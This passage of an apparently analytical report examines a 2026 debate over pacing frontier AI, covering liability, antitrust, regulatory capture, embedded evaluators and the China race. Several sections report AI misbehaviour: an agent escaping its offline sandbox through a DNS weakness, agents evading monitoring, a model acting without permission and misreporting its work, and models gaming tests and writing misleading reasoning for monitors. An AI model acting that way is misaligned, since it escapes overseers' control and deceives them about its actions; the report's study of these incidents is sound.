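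Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed a partial remedy in which courts would award punitive damages for small accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. A company would then pay for the risk it took while it still had the money. The Hugging Face attack would be an obvious candidate for such damages. Judges would have to estimate how close a minor incident came to disaster, and AI researchers disagree about that.

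Product liability also applies mainly to products that a company has put on the market. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that from December 9, 2026, the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person will not have to prove that the maker was careless. But the European rules compensate individuals, so Hugging Face, the company that an unreleased model attacked in July, would have to sue on other grounds, such as negligence. Product liability therefore gives a developer a good reason to hold back a risky release but much less reason to stop training.

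### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements purely to limit output, as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as a limit on output, in which case even a compelling safety argument would probably not make it legal.

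Safety might not be a good defence under the rule of reason either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence. Felstead expects courts to respond similarly to the claim that competition is too dangerous for the AI industry, although the scale of the possible harm to outsiders might make them more lenient. A company that loses such a case can owe three times the damage it caused. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government decides not to.

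The legal risk depends on how companies arrange to slow down. The table draws on Felstead for the different kinds of pause and on Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* for ordinary safety cooperation.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone to slow down | Little, because they have not agreed on anything | Rivals may carry on |
| Companies share information about threats, flaws and incidents | Low | Models may become safer, but nobody has to slow down |
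| Each company hires the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Uncertain | Slows the companies that take part |
| Companies promise one another to pause | High, and possibly illegal per se | Slows the companies that keep their promise |
| Congress requires all companies to pause | Very little | Slows every company the law covers |

The private arrangements most likely to slow the race carry the most legal risk. A joint pause works better if the companies commit to it, notify one another, check compliance and penalise cheating. Felstead points out that all these features also help a plaintiff prove that the companies made an agreement.

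Sacks is therefore right about safety discussions but wrong about a binding slowdown. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, and Lehane saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety. Discussing release dates, training budgets or the speed of development is much riskier. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". He asked only for a narrow waiver for safety conversations, but the companies' requests seem to have grown. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

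Only Congress can create a new antitrust exemption. It has already protected some joint research through the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, but the law firm Holland & Knight considers the protection partial. Federal agencies can issue guidance or review a specific plan and say whether they would challenge it. The Justice Department does this in a business review letter and the FTC in an advisory opinion. These documents may persuade a court, but they do not stop customers or states from suing.

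Companies have had little official guidance. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The Trump administration began an inquiry into new ones in February 2026 but had not issued any by July. In September Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was much more suspicious of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption.

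In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of outside antitrust specialists whether a joint slowdown should get special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that almost none of them wanted Congress to write an exemption, but several wanted the agencies to explain what they would allow. One recalled that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another worried that if safety could excuse a loss of competition, companies would soon cite other social goals too.

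Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued on September 18, six days after Amodei's essay. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs object to companies deciding together "that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*), not to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

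The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Altman's public statement that he agreed with Amodei helps them, but agreeing with an essay is different from promising to delay a product. They may also struggle to show harm. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a separate case in which a judge dismissed consumers' claims against Google because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. The AI subscribers may likewise need evidence that they would otherwise have had better models.

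### OpenAI's halted run and cancelled release

OpenAI stopped some of its most important work in September without waiting for an exemption or for its rivals. On September 20, an agent that OpenAI had meant to work offline reached a public chatbot during a training run by exploiting a weakness involving DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring software raised an alarm after 15 minutes and that the training run ended about two and a half hours later.

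OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported. The company announced the halt on September 25 and resumed reinforcement learning on October 1. OpenAI said the halt lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so it must have begun several days before the announcement.

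Even this short stop produced useful safety work. OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws that they could use to move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws before resuming training. The fixes make escape harder but do not make agents less likely to attempt it. METR and Redwood Research had separately found ways for agents to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had checked the fixes.

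On September 28, during the halt, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model did not quite meet the company's standard. It sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, used outside tools unsafely, and misreported what it had done. It was also less likely than earlier models to give up on difficult tasks, so OpenAI had to choose between that persistence and a model that stayed within its instructions.

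OpenAI still planned to use the underlying model for further rounds of reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. This is how a company would behave if liability and customers discouraged bad releases but nothing discouraged further training. Anthropic launched its Sonnet 5.5 model on the same day as the cancellation. Anthropic must have prepared the launch earlier, so the timing does not show that it took advantage of OpenAI's restraint, but it does show why a company might hesitate to hold back alone.

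### Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to pause training, alone if necessary, if a model's capabilities outran the safeguards that the policy required. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. The revised policy provided for a delay only if Anthropic both considered itself the leader in the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told *Time* magazine that stopping training while competitors went ahead would not help anyone.

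This is the reasoning of a company that slows only if its rival does, and it has some merit. If the most careful developer stops and the others do not, less careful companies will build the most capable models. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise, and it dropped the promise as its models were becoming more dangerous. Outsiders have good reason to doubt voluntary commitments that a company can revise when they become expensive, including the waiting period Anthropic has since adopted for its newest models.

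Anthropic was more cautious in the autumn than its revised policy required. It delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks, without any promise from OpenAI to do the same. Like OpenAI's halt, this supports Sacks's view that a leading company can slow down by itself. However, both steps lasted only weeks, and neither company had to give up its position at the frontier.

### Employees who think the strongest models cannot be released

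By late November, some of the companies' employees thought such measures were inadequate. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article drawing on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models.

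Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises two technical worries from the Axios report. Models rewarded for passing tests can learn to get around both the tests and their own safety restrictions. Models also increasingly hide their reasoning, and the most advanced ones reportedly write misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, developers are losing one of their main ways of noticing misbehaviour.

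Most of the sources were anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show how common their view is at two large companies. But they described models that almost nobody outside the companies can examine, and neither company contradicted them in its reply. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back releases even to its own disadvantage, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

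Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* mentions a compromise under which companies would offer the models' abilities through limited business, scientific and mathematical applications. Either plan would reduce the danger of customers misusing a model, but not the danger from models that companies run internally.

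### Whether development has slowed

No published measurement shows a slowdown so far. Altman said on September 29 that OpenAI's pacing "includes sometimes not training a model", according to AP (2026), but OpenAI and Anthropic both kept releasing more capable models. By the end of November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, at most two months after the planned date for the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable public model. However, companies usually begin work on a model long before they release it, so these releases are weak evidence of how fast the companies were training new models in the autumn.

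METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is better evidence about development. But the study ended in late October, about six weeks after Amodei's essay, too soon for a change of pace to show clearly. The announced delays are also small compared with the acceleration. OpenAI's 11 days of delay are 3 percent of a year. If Anthropic improved its models at 1.9 times its old rate but made no progress for six weeks, it would still make about 1.7 times as much progress in a year as it used to.

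Development may still be slower than it would have been without these delays. To check this, an outsider would need to know what the companies had planned, and the companies have an interest in describing their original plans as faster than they were. Embedded evaluators could compare internal schedules from before September with the dates when training runs began, and could see how much computing power went to capabilities research. METR could also repeat its estimate in 2027. If Anthropic's scores were then rising more slowly even though its computing power and use of AI had kept growing, deliberate restraint and harder research problems would both be plausible explanations.

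## Self-interest and regulatory capture as explanations of the companies' call

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry or firm shapes regulation for its own benefit, often at the expense of smaller rivals. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its classic form in 1971, and American aviation is a common example. The Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency, decided which airlines could fly between states. The established airlines wanted to keep competitors out, and in the 40 years before Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, the board did not admit one new company to the group of major carriers.

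In the dispute over AI, three things would count as evidence of regulatory capture: rules whose cost falls mainly on a company's rivals, a call for rules at a time that suits the company's finances, and special influence over who enforces the rules. A company could benefit in all three ways without a secret plan, and while sincerely believing its warnings.

### Accusations from the right and the left

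On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, accused Anthropic of pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). He was replying to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had described AI as a "real and mysterious creature". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, made the same point a week later and praised recent remarks by Vice President Vance.

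On a podcast in May 2025, quoted by Freedom Bunker, Sacks called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about" but saw no evidence for the level of alarm. He thought the exaggeration served an agenda, though he did not say that Anthropic had invented the dangers.

By August 2026 Sacks was criticising a more specific target, the standards body that Hassabis had proposed in July. He said Amodei was also behind the idea, and called it a "DMV for AI", after the motor vehicle offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He thought the body would be self-regulating in name only, since it would report to the government and approve models before release. He expected that models would wait in line for tests while China moved ahead, and that the arrangement would become "pure regulatory capture". According to Fortune (2026), he meant that Anthropic would frighten the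 government into strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source models.

A queue would also delay Anthropic's own models, so delay alone is not regulatory capture. It becomes capture if the wait bankrupts a start-up with enough cash for a year but does little harm to a company worth nearly a trillion dollars.

An article in The American Conservative makes a broader version of the charge, against all the companies that backed pacing. It argues that costly rules would keep out newcomers, that open models may be the real target, and that an agreement with China would restrain the cheap Chinese models that compete with Claude and ChatGPT. It compares the plan to the published rates of nineteenth-century railways, which made it harder for cartel members to offer secret discounts. The comparison is apt because inspectors who can verify that a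 company has kept a safety promise can also verify that it has kept a promise not to compete. But an agreement with China would be an odd way to protect Anthropic from Chinese competition, since the company already supports export controls that hurt those competitors more directly.

The article also refers to "bootleggers and Baptists", the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase for alliances between people who want a rule on moral grounds and people who profit from it. Baptists wanted shops to stop selling alcohol on Sundays, and so did bootleggers, who could then sell it illegally. Amodei's critics disagree about whether he is acting on moral grounds or for profit, and he may be doing both.

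In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, that AI needs regulation and that Amodei means what he says. But he objects to letting Amodei design the rules. Anthropic wants the government to require the tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, so every rival would have to change more than Anthropic would. Karpf would rather see the Federal Trade Commission enforce existing law more aggressively. He overstates his case when he writes that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei had asked in June for the government to have the power to block releases, but his central objection does not depend on that claim.

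### Who would pay for the rules

Anthropic usually answers that the laws it supports exempt small developers. According to The Decoder, California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires frontier developers to disclose their safety practices, mainly affects companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model has no duties under the law. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's state government relations, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED was less sure, because a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars to develop, and a handful of promising start-ups might reach the threshold.

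The exemption in Anthropic's newer proposals depends instead on computing power. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls for compulsory outside testing of models above a set threshold. A well-funded newcomer could cross that threshold before it had earned anything, so the exemption would protect ordinary start-ups but not the few new companies that might threaten Anthropic. There is still a good safety reason to disregard revenue, since a model's ability to help build a biological weapon doesn't depend on its maker's sales.

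Open models raise a similar difficulty. Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can obey an order to withdraw it, but a developer that has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot take back the copies people have downloaded. The rule would therefore be harder on open developers, and the inability to recall a model is also a reason to be more careful before releasing it openly. Restricting open models would also have a drawback. The American Conservative points out that Hugging Face used GLM, an open model, to analyse the July attack because safeguards on Claude's strongest versions blocked that kind of cybersecurity work.

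The first sign of capture is therefore partly present. The proposals spare small companies, but they would cost Anthropic less than most of its large rivals and would heavily burden open developers. These effects are reasons for lawmakers to adjust the threshold and the testing fees, but they do not show that testing is unnecessary.

### What the companies lobbied for

Most large AI companies opposed a strict AI bill in California in 2024, although they should have welcomed it if strict rules protect large companies. The bill, SB 1047 by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments, including one to limit the state's power to punish a company before any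 harm had occurred. After getting several of them, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it.

Anthropic asked legislators to weaken the law, which complicates both sides of the argument. A company seeking a burdensome law to crush its rivals would not have done so, but one that put safety above everything else might have accepted the stronger version. Amodei's explanation is that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a detailed law would probably have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real dangers.

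The following year, Anthropic was the only major AI company to openly support SB 53. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI used legal threats to pressure the law's supporters. Amodei says Anthropic also helped pass similar laws in New York and Illinois.

The companies differed just as much over preemption, a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own rules. In the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. OpenAI had already asked the White House for relief from state laws. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Amodei argued publicly against the freeze, saying that AI would change far too fast for a ten-year ban and that regulators could be left with no oversight at all. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. That October, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reported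 that the industry was still pressing for preemption together with Senator Ted Cruz.

A company seeking regulatory capture would clearly benefit from a weak federal law that overrides stricter state laws. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposed preemption unless the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own framework. That condition would have made Anthropic's proposal the standard for everyone else's. The law Amodei outlined in November moved further from preemption. It would let states pass stricter laws in most areas and leave companies liable for harm, both of which would expose Anthropic to more legal risk.

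Political spending followed the same division. Leading the Future, a political fund whose early donors included OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, supports candidates who favour light regulation. Meta set up its own funds. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* predicted that the industry's money would target Wiener and Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's law, in their House races. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want AI safeguards. People who worry about AI also have money, and Bores raised $1.2 million on the first day of his campaign.

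Sacks contrasted Amodei's "high-minded words" with the "mercenary deeds" of his lobbyists, and repeated the charge after the November essay. The public record gives it limited support. Anthropic has mostly lobbied for what Amodei says he wants, and against a federal freeze that much of the industry favoured. OpenAI's record is harder to reconcile with its leaders' warnings. Altman proposed federal licensing in 2023, but the company then opposed SB 1047, sought relief from state laws and backed limits on liability in Illinois. This suggests that OpenAI wanted to avoid binding rules, which is also self-interested but nearly the opposite of what Sacks alleges.

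### Anthropic's share offering

Amodei published his September essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, as of early November the company planned to hold the sale later that month, and it could be the largest such sale ever. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but says it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale.

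Critics suggest several ways that raising alarm might benefit AI companies. A product that could endanger the world sounds powerful and therefore valuable. Rules that keep out competitors would protect future profits. The American Conservative adds that AI companies lose money on enormous training runs, and that a joint slowdown would let them cut this spending without fear that a more aggressive rival would overtake them. This motive fits OpenAI and xAI better than Anthropic, which, according to Karpf, had just had two profitable quarters.

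The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Amodei recommended testing and auditing to the Senate in July 2023, when Anthropic was far from a public offering, and he asked for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration in June 2026. Only the demand to slow down was new in September, and it came two months after the Hugging Face attack. Sounding the alarm is also risky for a company about to sell shares. Investors may worry about regulation, and the delays Anthropic announced in the autumn postponed products that could have impressed them. Companies also have a legal reason to speak up, since buyers can sue if the offering documents leave out serious risks the company knew about.

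Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead to keep to its mission. Mowshowitz, who wants stricter rules than Amodei does, thinks this is true of only some decisions. Karpf's comparison is still fair, because Altman said he had postponed OpenAI's offering until at least 2027 over safety concerns, and Amodei made no such sacrifice. OpenAI's growing losses could also explain Altman's choice, as The American Conservative suggests.

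### A selfish motive and a true warning

A company's motive affects how much its warning should count. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI poses a catastrophic danger. Developers with nothing to gain might have a 90 percent chance of issuing a warning if the danger were real and a 10 percent chance if it were not. Because a warning would be nine times as likely if the danger were real, hearing one should raise the person's estimate from 10 to 50 percent.

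Now suppose that warnings are profitable, so the developers would issue one with 60 percent probability even if there were no danger. The warning is then only one and a half times as likely if the danger is real, and it should raise the estimate from 10 percent to about 14 percent. If the developers would be equally likely to issue it in either case, the estimate should stay at 10 percent. A selfish motive can therefore make the warning worthless as evidence, but it is not a reason to lower the estimate below 10 percent.

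Self-interest may distort the companies' assurances that they can build AI safely, as well as the warnings that critics attack. Albergotti (2025), who had covered companies for years, judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agrees that Anthropic's staff are worried but accuses the company of making the problem look solvable and so giving everyone an excuse to keep building. A company that sells AI and calls itself careful gains most if people believe both that the danger is real and that careful companies can manage it. Amodei's statement that developers can build AI safely therefore deserves at least as much suspicion as his warning about swarms of agents.

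### The terms for evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators could make the public less dependent on what the companies choose to tell it, but only if the companies do not control them. The accusation of capture has the most substance on this point. Amodei said in September that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* quoted two people who said that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as October 5. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports.

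Anthropic announced better terms for METR on October 15. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports on the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

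METR is the only evaluator with these rights. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information than those in the lowest and may publish without approval. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

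OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks. Apollo Research is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is examining alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is looking for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire is analysing what happens inside models during training. Apollo's published terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes them at length.

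| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk | Apollo may talk freely to pre-approved staff, but must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Limits on information | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and records, depending on the assessment |
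| Redactions | Only in narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Publication | No veto | Two reports; Apollo may use what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz thinks the four organisations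 are good choices and the programme is worth having, but that it does not meet Altman's promise.

Either company could end its arrangement. Karpf points out that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as his model, work inside banks because the law requires it. He thinks the better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Amodei's proposal for compulsory evaluators would answer much of this objection, provided someone other than the companies chose and paid the evaluators.

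### METR's ties to Anthropic

Critics allege a financial connection between METR and Anthropic, which it inspects. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, put a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites a Forbes estimate that the stake was at most 0.8 percent of the company, which would be worth over $7 billion at Anthropic's May valuation. The writer Kevin Bass alleges that this wealth helps fund METR through the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded that grantmaker, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Protos did not check Bass's account. Moskovitz replied that the shares bring him no personal benefit, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive said that the shares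 did not literally go to his organisation.

METR says that it is funded by donations and has never accepted money from AI companies, though they give it large amounts of free access to their models. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its published but incomplete list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. The rule on employees used to be less strict. METR's chief executive, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it would accept donations from laboratory staff below the senior ranks, up to half of its funding, and that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

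Nobody has shown that money changed any of METR's findings. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's August risk report in November, shortly before the planned share sale. This looks like independence, although a critic who believes that alarm about AI raises Anthropic's value could call the criticism a favour. But if both reassuring and alarming findings count as signs of bias, no finding could be evidence that METR is unbiased.

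METR's dependence on access is a more serious problem than the chain of donations, and METR admits that it affected the wording of the Hugging Face report. Karpf quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. Pay adds to the pressure. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects evaluators who earn a fraction of that to eventually apply for one.

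### The payments to Accenture

The consulting firm Accenture has a more direct conflict of interest. On September 18 Anthropic chose Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. The American Conservative misreported this as a $1 billion payment from Anthropic to Accenture. But AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly for now, though it would prefer pooled or government money in the long run.

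Accenture has also sold services based on Claude since 2025, according to ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026). On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they evaluate. Accenture does not meet that condition, and it seems not to meet Anthropic's own requirements either. Those requirements, published a month later, include financial independence from the company under review.

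An investment of $200 million a year is roughly a quarter of 1 percent of Accenture's revenue, so the firm as a whole could afford to lose the contract, though the people at Faculty who write the reports might be more reluctant to lose it. Anthropic also told Reuters that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while those evaluators learned how its models work. An inspector whom the company chooses and pays, and whose reports it may approve, closely matches the third sign of capture. METR's terms are much better, which suggests that Anthropic could offer the same terms to other evaluators.

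### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three researchers who had worked closely with outside safety organisations. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that he was dismissed for the way he had communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job", in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really dismissed because he had repeatedly warned that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

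Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang thought the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders could be next.

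OpenAI said it fired three safety researchers after an investigation found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, but did not say what else the three had done.

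An outsider cannot tell which of these accounts is right. OpenAI may have had a legitimate reason that it could not publish, or the researchers may have been punished for doing their jobs too well. Korbak feared that the company would use the dismissals as a pretext to withdraw from METR, but OpenAI signed its new agreement with METR about five weeks later. The November terms still give employees little protection. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo with a concern, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they can discuss it properly, and that employee will know that three colleagues were dismissed in October.

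## The argument that slowing down would let China win

Some opponents of a slowdown, whatever the companies' reasons for wanting one, object that American developers would hold back while Chinese developers carried on. On September 22, 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its edge to China if it had a moratorium. *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China*, an article from China's state-run Global Times carried by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, cites Reuters for his remarks. In a clip from a Brookings podcast, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said, "The U.S. cannot lose to China in the AI arms race."

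The argument runs as follows:

1. The United States leads China in AI.
2. China would not match an American slowdown.
3. China would therefore catch up and overtake.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the added danger of moving fast.

AI companies and their investors helped spread this argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a 2021 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which warned that China's plans "should concern all Americans". Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and many of its members came from the industry.

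### What Amodei accepts

Dario Amodei shares the fear behind the argument but draws a different conclusion from it. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes him as writing in September that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". In a passage quoted in Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he says that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists how he would achieve this: limits on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, better protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorised copying of their abilities.

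Amodei sees the lead as giving American companies time to work on safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to preserve it. "We must stay ahead", he said in November, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). But Bessent has also called China's position "trailing substantially", and Trump, who says that "whoever wins SI wins", also says the country leads "by a lot". If they are right, the United States could slow down at least modestly and still lead.

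### How far behind China is

A December 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind the United States in AI, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. It draws on two calculations. Epoch AI, a research group, compares when American and Chinese models of similar ability became public and finds an average gap of about seven months. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think-tank, starts from the computing power of the leading American companies, which is about 16 times that of the Chinese ones. On past trends, this should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months by training on the output of American models, which leaves a gap of about 6.5 months.

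The two results agree, but the figure for copying rests on little evidence. IFP based it partly on experiments in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained smaller models on the output of its own R1 model. DeepSeek could see all of R1's reasoning, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from customers.

Release dates probably understate the lead, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The analysis suggests adding two months for this, which would bring Epoch's figure to about nine months. Other measures make the gap look tiny. The Global Times article cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the difference in test scores between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, but that figure alone doesn't show how long China would need to catch up.

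Qian also examines several advantages that might let China catch up with fewer chips, and finds them weak. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace missing chips. Only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese, so companies in both countries pretrain their models on much the same, mostly Western, internet.

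When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that the fear of China is partly psychological. An official who can't say how large a lead is enough will oppose a slowdown however large the measured lead is.

### Why a slower leader may slow its followers

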